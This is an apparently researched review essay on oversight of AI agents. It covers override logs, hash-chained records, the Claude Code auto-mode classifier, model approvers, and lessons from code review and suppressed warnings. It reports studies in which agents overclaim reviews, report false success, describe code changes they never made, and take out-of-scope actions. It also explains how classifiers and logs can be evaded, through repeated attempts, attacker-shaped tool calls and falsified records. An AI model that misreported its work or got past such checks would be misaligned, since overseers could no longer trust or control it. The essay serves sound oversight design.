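Logs often have many readers, such as system administrators, outside auditors and the company that runs the monitoring software. Suppose the agent justifies releasing the spending summary by writing, "The summary leaves out the competitor's rate of 640 a day." The contractor never sees the rate, but everyone with access to the log can. The agent's explanation for refusing to release a text can also leak information, because it may repeat the sensitive part.

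The simplest remedy is to write reasons that point to evidence instead of repeating it. A reason such as "Contains totals only; see ledger query 118" lets an auditor with ledger access check the claim but reveals little to other readers. If a field must contain a secret, the log can encrypt it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that encrypts entry contents by default and lets its owner disclose one entry at a time. Zhao recommends that a second, independent log keep only the fields needed to decide whether the agent followed the policy.

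### How accurate model-written reasons are

Even without an attacker, a model's account of its own work may be wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of the reports from those runs, 80.4% were misleading, with 52.8% claiming a complete review and 27.5% not mentioning the gap.

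The five scenarios were designed to demand thoroughness, so these rates do not carry over to every task. But "I compared the account number with every contract on file" is this kind of claim, and an approver cannot verify it by looking at the payment.

Models' descriptions of visible work seem to be more reliable. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,247 code changes proposed by agents with the agents' descriptions of them. An automatic score flagged 1.7% of the descriptions as clearly inconsistent with the code. The score is crude. It compares features such as length and the types of file mentioned, and it caught only 55% of the mismatches in a human-checked sample. The researchers also classified inconsistent descriptions by hand and found that the most common fault, at 45.4%, was describing changes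 that the code did not contain.

Reviewers accepted only 28.3% of the flagged changes, compared with 80.0% of the rest. They could compare the descriptions with the code, so they may have noticed the false ones, or the flagged changes may have been worse in other ways.

Agents may also make fewer false claims when an independent process can check their actions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that reported success when the state of the system showed otherwise. On one benchmark, the rate was 3% in a setting with such a check and 44% to 52% in settings without one. The settings may also differ in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

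### Whether explanations increase approval of wrong output

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each group had 25 people.

| Explanation shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
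|---|---|---|
| none | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| arguments that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. The direction of the results fits that conclusion, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments. The increase in accepted wrong answers, from 54.2% to 58.0%, could easily be chance, and the drop to 46.9% is also uncertain.

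*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that model-written explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. With explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the answers. They also recovered from 47.5% of the model's mistakes, up from 27.5%.

The two studies may differ because an LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation against the text. Someone looking at an unfamiliar account number can't check an explanation unless the approval screen also shows the contract.

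Clearer presentation alone may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people checking agents' work. An improved display of the agent's steps had no clear effect on their accuracy but made them more confident. Their confidence rose most when they wrongly judged the output to be correct.

For the invoice, these results suggest adding a field for evidence against the claim. A fixed rule could fill it with "This account differs from the one in the contract, and the only notice of the change is the email itself." The supervisor would then see why a phone call may be needed, alongside the reason to pay.

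### What a tamper-evident log proves

An append-only log accepts new entries but provides no way to change old ones. A tamper-evident log also makes changes detectable, usually by means of a hash chain. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, entry number i stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, contentsᵢ),

where H computes a fingerprint and hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone changes the amount in entry 12, its fingerprint no longer matches. Correcting that fingerprint breaks entry 13, and so on to the end of the log.

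But anyone who controls the whole log can recompute every fingerprint from entry 12 onward. They can also delete the most recent entries, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for agents that design genetic sequences, acknowledges both weaknesses in its own log. The remedy is to regularly deposit the latest fingerprint and the number of entries with an outside party. An auditor can then detect whether anyone has rewritten entries that were made before the last deposit.

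Large logs often use a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. The system computes a fingerprint of each entry, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. Proving that an entry belongs to the log takes only one fingerprint from each level, or about 27 for 80 million entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of that size took 3 kilobytes. The finance office could use such a proof to show an auditor the record of one payment without handing over the others.

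None of this shows that an entry was true when the agent's software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's log and then made the software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had not produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

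Careful reading does not reliably reveal altered records. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Comparing the records with a separate log of the traffic between the software and the model worked far better. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

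### Finding overrides that nobody logged

An auditor who wants to review every override needs a complete log, but a hash chain cannot show that a log is complete. Zhao proves this by comparing two cases. In one, the agent makes three payments and logs all three. In the other, it makes four payments but logs only the same three. The logs are identical, and every fingerprint and signature in them is intact, so an auditor cannot tell the cases apart from the log alone.

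The auditor needs a record that the agent's software does not write. For payments, this is the bank statement. The auditor matches each payment on the statement to a log entry, and each logged payment to the statement. For email, a mail gateway that every outgoing message must pass through can record the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The record of the supervisor's approval should likewise come from the system where the supervisor signed in, because the agent could write "supervisor confirmed" in its log even if the supervisor had not. The phone system can show that the supervisor called the supplier, but probably not what they said.

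The claim that a supervisor approved every exception is refuted if even one payment on the statement has no approval in a complete approval log. Supporting the claim is harder because every payment has to be accounted for. If part of the log has been lost, the affected payments are "undecidable" under Zhao's rule, because a missing record does not show that nobody approved them.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but it leaves most of these choices open. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Zhao notes that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

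A permanent log can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. aiAuthZ addresses this by encrypting the sensitive contents of an entry and erasing them after a set period. The chain covers fingerprints of the contents, so it still passes verification afterwards. However, a fingerprint can reveal a short value even after the contents are erased. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, so anyone with its fingerprint can recover it by trying them all, unless the system added a secret random value to the number before computing the fingerprint.

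## People and models as approvers

The supervisor who phoned the supplier had one unusual payment to review, but a developer using a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests in a day, most of them for harmless commands. Agent makers have responded by handing many of these approvals to a second model. Whether that helps depends on how well people were reviewing the requests and on what information the model has about each one.

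### How often people catch a dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval before running most commands. In its auto mode, a language model classifier allows or blocks each action instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

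Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the decision to change the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

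| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed flat.

The table also shows that adding a person after the classifier would have helped little. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, though this is based on only six refusals.

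The testers' catch rates are far below the roughly 37% that PerMIT's pooled confirmations need with their example settings.

The 13.6% figure may not hold in other settings. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for a new default. The testers were not risking their own projects, and a developer might look harder at a command that would delete their own work. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get through more of them. Nobody had to write down a reason for approving, so the study cannot show whether requiring one would have helped.

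A much smaller experiment gave a very different figure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

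The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command among many good ones. Real approval queues are probably closer to Anthropic's test. The overreach in Yan's study was also milder, and 88% of the participants who approved every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

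Participants in Yan's study did not reject more overreach when they were asked less often. For another 44 participants, a model allowed eight of the harmless actions and left the participants to decide on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. They approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% among those who saw all 18 prompts. A third group set rules in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. Prudentia prompts people less often, which may therefore save them time without making them more careful.

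### Approval in everyday use

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one prompt in a hundred deserved refusal. Interpreting an approval rate requires knowing how many of the requests were bad.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% whose rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely.

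*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, approval prompts showed only the command, not its effect on the files.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm, and 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

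### Why people refuse plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests, so they are evidently able to refuse.

The user sees a plan once, before the work starts, and can compare it with what they wanted because it is written in terms of their own goal. Commands come up in the middle of the work, and the user may not be able to tell from a command's text what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a routine command to clean up and rebuild a project, which deletes temporary files in one folder but source code in another because the cleanup instructions are in a separate file. Refusing a plan also leads naturally to a better one, whereas refusing a command may only leave the agent stuck. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 practitioners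 and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach.

Habits formed in code review may play a part too, since reviewing code is an established professional duty and permission prompts are a recent interruption. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often.

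The 39% is not a catch rate, however, because someone who rejects a plan may just prefer a different software library. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. Still, the gap is another reason to put the terms of an override, such as the phone call to the supplier, into the plan before the agent opens any mail.

### Habituation and accountability

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues measured it with brain imaging and eye tracking as people viewed security warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment with app permission warnings, people heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing appearance.

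Changing how a request looks can bring back attention, but attention is of limited use to someone who cannot interpret the request. A supervisor who doesn't recognize an account number learns nothing more about it by looking at it longer. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and that only 3% of survey respondents answered all the comprehension questions correctly.

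A required justification works on a different principle. It makes approvers expect to answer for their decisions. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make it worse. It most reliably produces careful, self-critical thought when people learn about it before they form an opinion, and when the audience

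- has views they don't know,
- cares about accuracy,
- is interested in how they decided and not only in the outcome,
- is reasonably well informed, and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

People tend to say what they know their audience wants to hear and to defend decisions they have already committed to. The review is narrative and gives no overall effect size.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same researchers found that students made fewer such errors when they expected to account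 for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What people had to account for mattered, so an office that measures its approvers mainly on speed may not get the same benefit.

Most justification fields don't meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. If the field appears after the approver has clicked "approve", the approver is defending a decision already made. If nobody reads the log, the approver has no audience. The finance office could do better by telling supervisors in advance that an auditor will compare some approvals with the contracts and phone records. This is an extrapolation from short experiments, mostly with students, and none of them tested people who had already written dozens of reasons that day.

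### What a model approver sees

Models don't get tired over a session, but they can be persuaded. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes everything else the agent wrote, so that the agent cannot argue for its own action. It also removes all tool outputs, where an attacker's text would usually enter. This largely prevents the invoice from influencing the approver through the agent's written reason. However, the classifier still sees the tool call, and an attacker may have influenced its contents.

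The classifier makes a quick first pass that errs toward blocking, then a slower second pass that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the full process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

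In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, does not authorize overwriting a project's shared history. Anthropic therefore says that auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each call by hand when working on production systems.

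Removing tool outputs from the classifier's input makes overrides harder to judge. Given the request "pay the supplier's latest invoice" and a call that pays 48,000 to account 73918405, the classifier cannot determine whether the account number came from the contract or from a thief's email. A label could identify the source without exposing the classifier to the email. In *SudoBench* (2026), Siu, Shi and colleagues tested ten models on pairs of matching requests, one authorized and one unauthorized. The models carried out the authorized request and refused the other in 5.8% of pairs when given no context about authority, and in 49% when given a source label on each tool result and a list of what the user may do. Even with this context, the models failed on 37% of the authorized requests, and Siu and colleagues conclude that authorization checks belong in the software around the model.

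Wu, Chen and colleagues show the approver a command's effects as well as its text. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows an approving model what changed, and discards the changes if the model rejects them. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. This approach works for files but not for actions that can't be undone, such as bank transfers.

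### Errors that the agent and the approver share

Anthropic's 89% came from obviously dangerous commands. An independent test covered actions that were ordinary in themselves but outside what the user had authorized. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks from the benchmark introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and under the answer key only the user's own files may be deleted.

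The three products' approving models let through 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% to 37% of the authorized ones. A statistical test showed no reliable evidence that the models could tell the two kinds apart.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. The agent proposed these actions and the approver approved them because neither had been given the rule. Using a different model for the approver would not remove this kind of shared error. Codex, whose agent and approver were different models, had a higher miss rate than Claude Code or Qwen Code. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions to stronger models, misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. Misses for Claude Code fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the software counts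 a refusal as a block.

Adding one sentence to the request that stated the permitted scope had a far larger effect on the same recorded actions:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | With the scope stated | Authorized actions blocked | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

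When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

The result somewhat overstates the benefit of written rules, because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key and the benchmark's requests are ambiguous by design. An office has to write its rules without such a key. The finding still supports including the rule in the record of every override and showing it to the approver before the decision. Employees may know a rule such as "A new account needs a phone call to the number in the contract", but neither model has ever read it.

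Some errors remained even when the approver recognized that an action was poorly authorized. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's approver rated 30 actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk, but still approved 16 of them. For 15 of the 16, its stated reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. A fixed rule could have refused these actions based on their low authorization rating.

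### A separate model that judges releases

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a model for confidentiality decisions. In its system, FlowSeal, ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message or shared document. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is neither approved nor banned, the code calls a separate model with two inputs, the protected records and the proposed text. The model returns "safe" if the text reveals nothing derived from the records, and "blocked" otherwise.

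FlowSeal calls this declassification, but it is narrower than ordinary declassification. A correct "safe" verdict means the text never contained the secret, so the model is removing a label that label creep had attached. The model could clear the note telling Marco to expect an answer on Friday. It should block the contractor's spending summary, which derives from the ledger, and the agent would have to ask the ledger's owner for permission.

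In the main test, an outsider invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. Shim and colleagues also replaced the checking model with fixed answers:

| Checker | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| separate model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| always "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| always "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The model is therefore more useful than an approver that always gives the same answer. The leak rate was somewhat higher, at 2.2%, when the attacker split the request across two channels. When the data's owner was willing to consent, FlowSeal's agent delivered 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents with other defenses. This was mainly because FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often.

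Under the system's confidentiality theorem, no protected information reaches an unauthorized recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers "safe". The code guarantees that the check takes place, but not that the verdict is correct. An attacker may influence the proposed text, which is one of the checker's two inputs. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so their results don't show how the checker handles text written to persuade it. The checker gives no explanation, to avoid leaking secrets, so the log contains a verdict but no justification.

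### Responsibility in teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about having several agents check each other when one model's approval is unreliable. It follows up *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues). In one task, either a single agent or a team of a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. They could not do both, so the result showed which goal they had favored.

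With three of the five Claude models tested, the teams' software caught fewer cases than a single agent's, by 35 to 59 percentage points. With the other two, the gap was at most about 5 points. Team members were less likely to test the complete system, and when they did notice missed patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the social psychology finding that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. Across the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the system, found the harm and tried to fix it.

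Peer review among agents did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, usually closed it. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable arrangement. On a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well.

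None of these agents was approving overrides, but a payment pipeline could fail in the same way. The agent that reads the invoice may leave the account number for the payment agent to check, while the payment agent treats it as already checked. The office should name one approver who must compare the number with the contract and can stop the payment.

Delegation can also make a request look more authorized than it is. Anthropic notes that when one agent gives a task to another, the second agent receives it as if it were a user's instruction. The classifier therefore reviews the task at the handoff, while it is still clear that the task came from an agent and not the user.

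### What a model approver does to a guarantee

A fixed rule supports a statement about every possible input. If the payment tool accepts only accounts on file, then whatever the attacker writes,

payment runs ⟹ account is on file.

With a model as approver, the statement becomes

payment runs ⟹ the account belongs to the supplier, or the model made a mistake.

The second statement covers more cases, including the supplier who has changed banks. But its strength depends on an error rate, which someone has to measure and which may change with a new model version or a new kind of attack.

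An attacker may also get several tries. If the model misses a share m of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code with synthetic attacks, and after improvements the classifier missed 7% of them. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If attempts were independent, a 7% miss rate would give an attacker about a 20% chance of getting through in three attempts and a 77% chance in 20. Repeating an identical attempt would lower these chances, because the classifier would probably give the same answer, but an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better. A fixed rule gives the same answer however many times an attacker tries.

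Fixed rules can be badly chosen, as in the case of Microsoft's condition that is always true. But an auditor can find such an error by reading the rule, and can find a model's errors only by testing the model.

A fixed rule and a model can work together if the rule sets the limits and the model decides only within them. APPA's mandates do this, and engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings and leave the rest to auto mode. In the finance office, a model might approve payments of up to 500 to accounts already on file, while every new account number goes to the supervisor. A thief who fooled the model could trigger a small payment to a known supplier but could not add an account of their own.

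## Evidence from code review and suppressed warnings

Agents have not been asking for approval long enough to show whether reviewers stay careful over the years. Programmers have been making exceptions to automatic checks for much longer. They silence warnings, switch off a language's safety rules for a few lines, and approve each other's changes, often leaving a written record.

### The app-store study

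The closest precedent for a logged justification is an experiment with Android apps from 2014. Ernst, Just and colleagues, in *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store*, designed a review process for organizations that need unusually safe apps:

1. The developer submits source code with labels that state where data comes from and where it may go. A short list, about six lines on average, names the flows the app needs, such as "location to internet".
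2. A type checker compares the code with the labels and the list, and warns about any flow it cannot rule out.
3. If the developer believes a warning is false, they declassify the data and write a justification.
4. An auditor at the app store checks both the justification and the declassification against the code.

The researchers tried this on 11 apps totaling 9,437 lines of code. Team members added the labels and justifications, and two graduate students who had never used the tool or seen the apps acted as auditors. The paper reports 26 declassifications, fewer than three per 1,000 lines, but its per-app figures add up to 27, which is also the number the auditors reviewed.

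The audit took 269 minutes. About 35% of that time was spent on the lists of flows. The other 175 minutes or so were spent on the 27 declassifications and 213 conditional statements that might leak information implicitly, or about 44 seconds per item.

The auditors approved 26 of the 27 justifications and rejected one, which the developer then corrected. This approval rate is close to the 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts and just as hard to interpret, because nobody had planted a false justification for the auditors to find. The only malicious app among the 11 contained no declassifications.

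A larger test with hired attackers did not fill this gap. Five companies wrote 72 apps, 57 of them malicious, and the researchers' checker detected 82% of the malicious ones. But the companies supplied no labels or lists of flows, so there were no written declassifications to judge. One company cited automatic updates to explain why an app needed internet access, which shows how easily a developer can give a plausible reason. Ernst and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could use a misleading explanation to persuade an auditor to approve malware.

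The same test offers some support for concentrating review on flows and overrides. In one round, four PhD students with other analysis tools spent an average of 9.5 hours on each app and classified 60% correctly. The researchers, using their checker and some simple search tools, spent 42 minutes and classified 80% correctly. The gap was smaller in a later round, when the group with other tools took 2.3 hours and got 63% right, while the researchers took 1.25 hours and got 75% right. The researchers' familiarity with their own tool may explain some of the difference.

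These results apply best to overrides written into an agent's program, such as an `endorse` in an LLMbda plan that many runs reuse, because someone can audit that line once, before any data arrives. The results apply poorly to approvals of single tool calls. An auditor can check the claim "this database query never returns private data" by reading the code, but no code shows whether an account number belongs to the supplier. The students also reviewed only 27 declassifications in total, while someone reviewing tool calls may face that many every day.

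### Warnings that developers silence

Static analysis tools search code for likely mistakes without running it. Developers can silence a warning with a comment or setting called a suppression. A suppression resembles an agent's "don't ask again" rule more than a single approval, because it still applies after the code changes.

In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects and studied ten of the projects in detail. In those ten, 952 of 1,873 suppressions no longer suppressed anything. The share ranged from 3 of 104 in one project to 136 of 138 in another. One cause was that the tool's makers had renamed a warning, and 99 suppressions still used the old name.

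A useless suppression can start hiding warnings again. The researchers followed 1,537 suppressions through successive versions of the code and found 59 that came to hide more warnings than before, at least 184 more in all. One comment at the top of a file initially hid three warnings and later hid another 56, which concerned a different part of the program. In 36 of the 59 cases, someone other than the suppression's author made the change that triggered the new warnings. Nobody had decided to ignore those warnings, and the developers probably never saw them.

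That is under 4% of the suppressions, and the study doesn't establish how many of the hidden warnings were about real faults. The mechanism is still a concern for agents' standing rules, especially if several employees' agents share them.

Exceptions also tend to persist. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines the exclusions that security teams add to attack-detection rules to stop false alarms. Of 1,584 exclusions, 87.2% were still in place when the study ended, and an estimated 90% last at least a year. This does not prove neglect, since an exclusion for a harmless backup program may remain appropriate for a decade.

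Of the changes that narrowed a rule, 31% only added a value to an existing exclusion. An auditor who counts exclusions would miss these changes, because they widen an exclusion without adding a new one. A company that counts its agents' standing permissions would similarly miss every new recipient that someone adds to an approved list.

### The reasons developers give

Data on how often developers explain suppressions are poor. Hu and colleagues report that many commits give no reason. They then examined 113 suppressions added in commits whose messages mentioned the analysis tool, where explanations should be more common. They found or reconstructed a specific reason for 77, in some cases only by reproducing the warning and studying the code. An auditor of agent overrides often couldn't reconstruct a reason this way, because the model's context and the state of outside systems may be gone.

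*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) classified samples of suppressions from Java projects by reading the surrounding code. In only 4% to 5%, the tool had simply made a mistake. In another 34% to 40%, the tool had matched the right pattern but assumed something that did not hold for that program. In roughly 27% to 34%, the warning was correct and the developers had put off fixing the problem or decided not to. Java's suppression annotations have a field for a justification, but the paper does not report how often developers filled it in.

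If a tool had required a reason, an honest one for about three in ten of these suppressions would have been something like "the warning is right, but we aren't fixing this now". A form that only accepts explanations of why the rule does not apply would encourage people to invent one. The same could happen in the finance office, where the contractor sometimes needs a figure that the label correctly marks as confidential. The record should let the approver say so and state who accepted the risk.

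The closest thing to a test of requiring justifications comes from a programming course that Hu and colleagues also studied. The course told 46 student teams to fix every useful warning and justify the rest in a report. Sixteen teams left no warnings, and the other 30 left 274. The researchers attributed 34 of these to students' mistakes and considered the justifications for the remaining 240 sound. There were only 64 distinct justifications because one reason often covered several warnings.

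Requiring a reason can produce mostly sound explanations, at least when each team has about nine warnings to explain and knows that an instructor will read the report. The course had no comparison group without the requirement, and it met several of the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking.

Tool makers have started to manage suppressions more actively. Microsoft (2025) announced better tracking and justification of suppressed warnings in its C++ analyzer. The Python tool that Hu and colleagues studied can report useless suppressions, but only if someone turns the option on. A thread on the Java developers' mailing list, *RFR* (Joelsson, 2025), discusses a compiler warning for the same purpose. An agent system could do this easily, since its log already records which calls each standing rule has let through. It could list the rules that nothing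 has matched for months and show each remaining rule's author what the rule has allowed.

### Safety comments in Rust

The programming language Rust prevents many memory errors by rejecting code that might cause them. Programmers can lift some of these checks by marking code `unsafe`, but they then have to meet conditions that the compiler cannot verify. Documentation is supposed to state those conditions, which makes `unsafe` an override with a written reason attached.

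Safety documentation is often weak even in Rust's standard library. *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* (Cui and Xu, 2023) studied 416 of the library's unsafe functions and other interfaces, found inconsistent or insufficient descriptions, and sorted the safety conditions into 19 kinds. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025) builds on this by turning the conditions into standard tags. Its tool checks whether the tags on code match the requirements of the functions that code calls. The work led to corrected documentation for 27 interfaces.

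The tool can detect when a programmer forgot to address a condition, but not when a claim is false. Override records could use tags in the same way. If the payments policy requires the tags "account confirmed by phone" and "amount matches the order", software can reject a record that lacks either.

*A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) cites an examination of 170 bugs in which memory errors typically appeared in safe code, although the fault lay in unsafe code. Similarly, after a bad endorsement, the payment can go through normally and the problem can appear weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money. An investigator can trace the problem to its cause only if the record connects the payment to the endorsement.

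### Security flaws that reviewers miss

In code review, a developer other than the author reads a change before it becomes part of the program. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 participants, most of them professional software engineers, a change with two security flaws: it wrote sensitive user data into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm experts have long considered broken. The groups differed only in their instructions.

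| Instructions | Participants | Found the data leak | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| review the change | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| the same, with a general security checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| the same, with a checklist tailored to this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A one-sentence instruction made a very large difference. Participants who missed the leak without this instruction often said they had been concentrating on other things, such as the structure of the code. Three people said finding the weak algorithm wasn't their job, and one wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' hospital task that left safety checks to their teammates made a similar assumption.

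The checklists added no statistically reliable benefit. This is evidence against the idea that more required fields will make approvers more careful, because the checklists worked much like a form with required fields. Participants had to mark each item "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", and the software warned them about items they had left open. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 called it helpful, but ten of those thought they would have found the flaws anyway. Earlier checklist experiments that Braz and colleagues review give mixed results.

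What reviewers knew also limited how much a checklist helped. Most of those who missed MD5 despite having a checklist said they hadn't known it was weak. A field for answering "Is this algorithm secure?" does not help someone who believes that it is.

Participants who took longer were more likely to find the leak, and those who reported interruptions were less likely to. Neither factor was reliably associated with finding the weak algorithm, perhaps because spotting it depends on whether a reviewer recognizes the name MD5. Participants chose how long to spend, so the study cannot show that slowing reviewers down would help.

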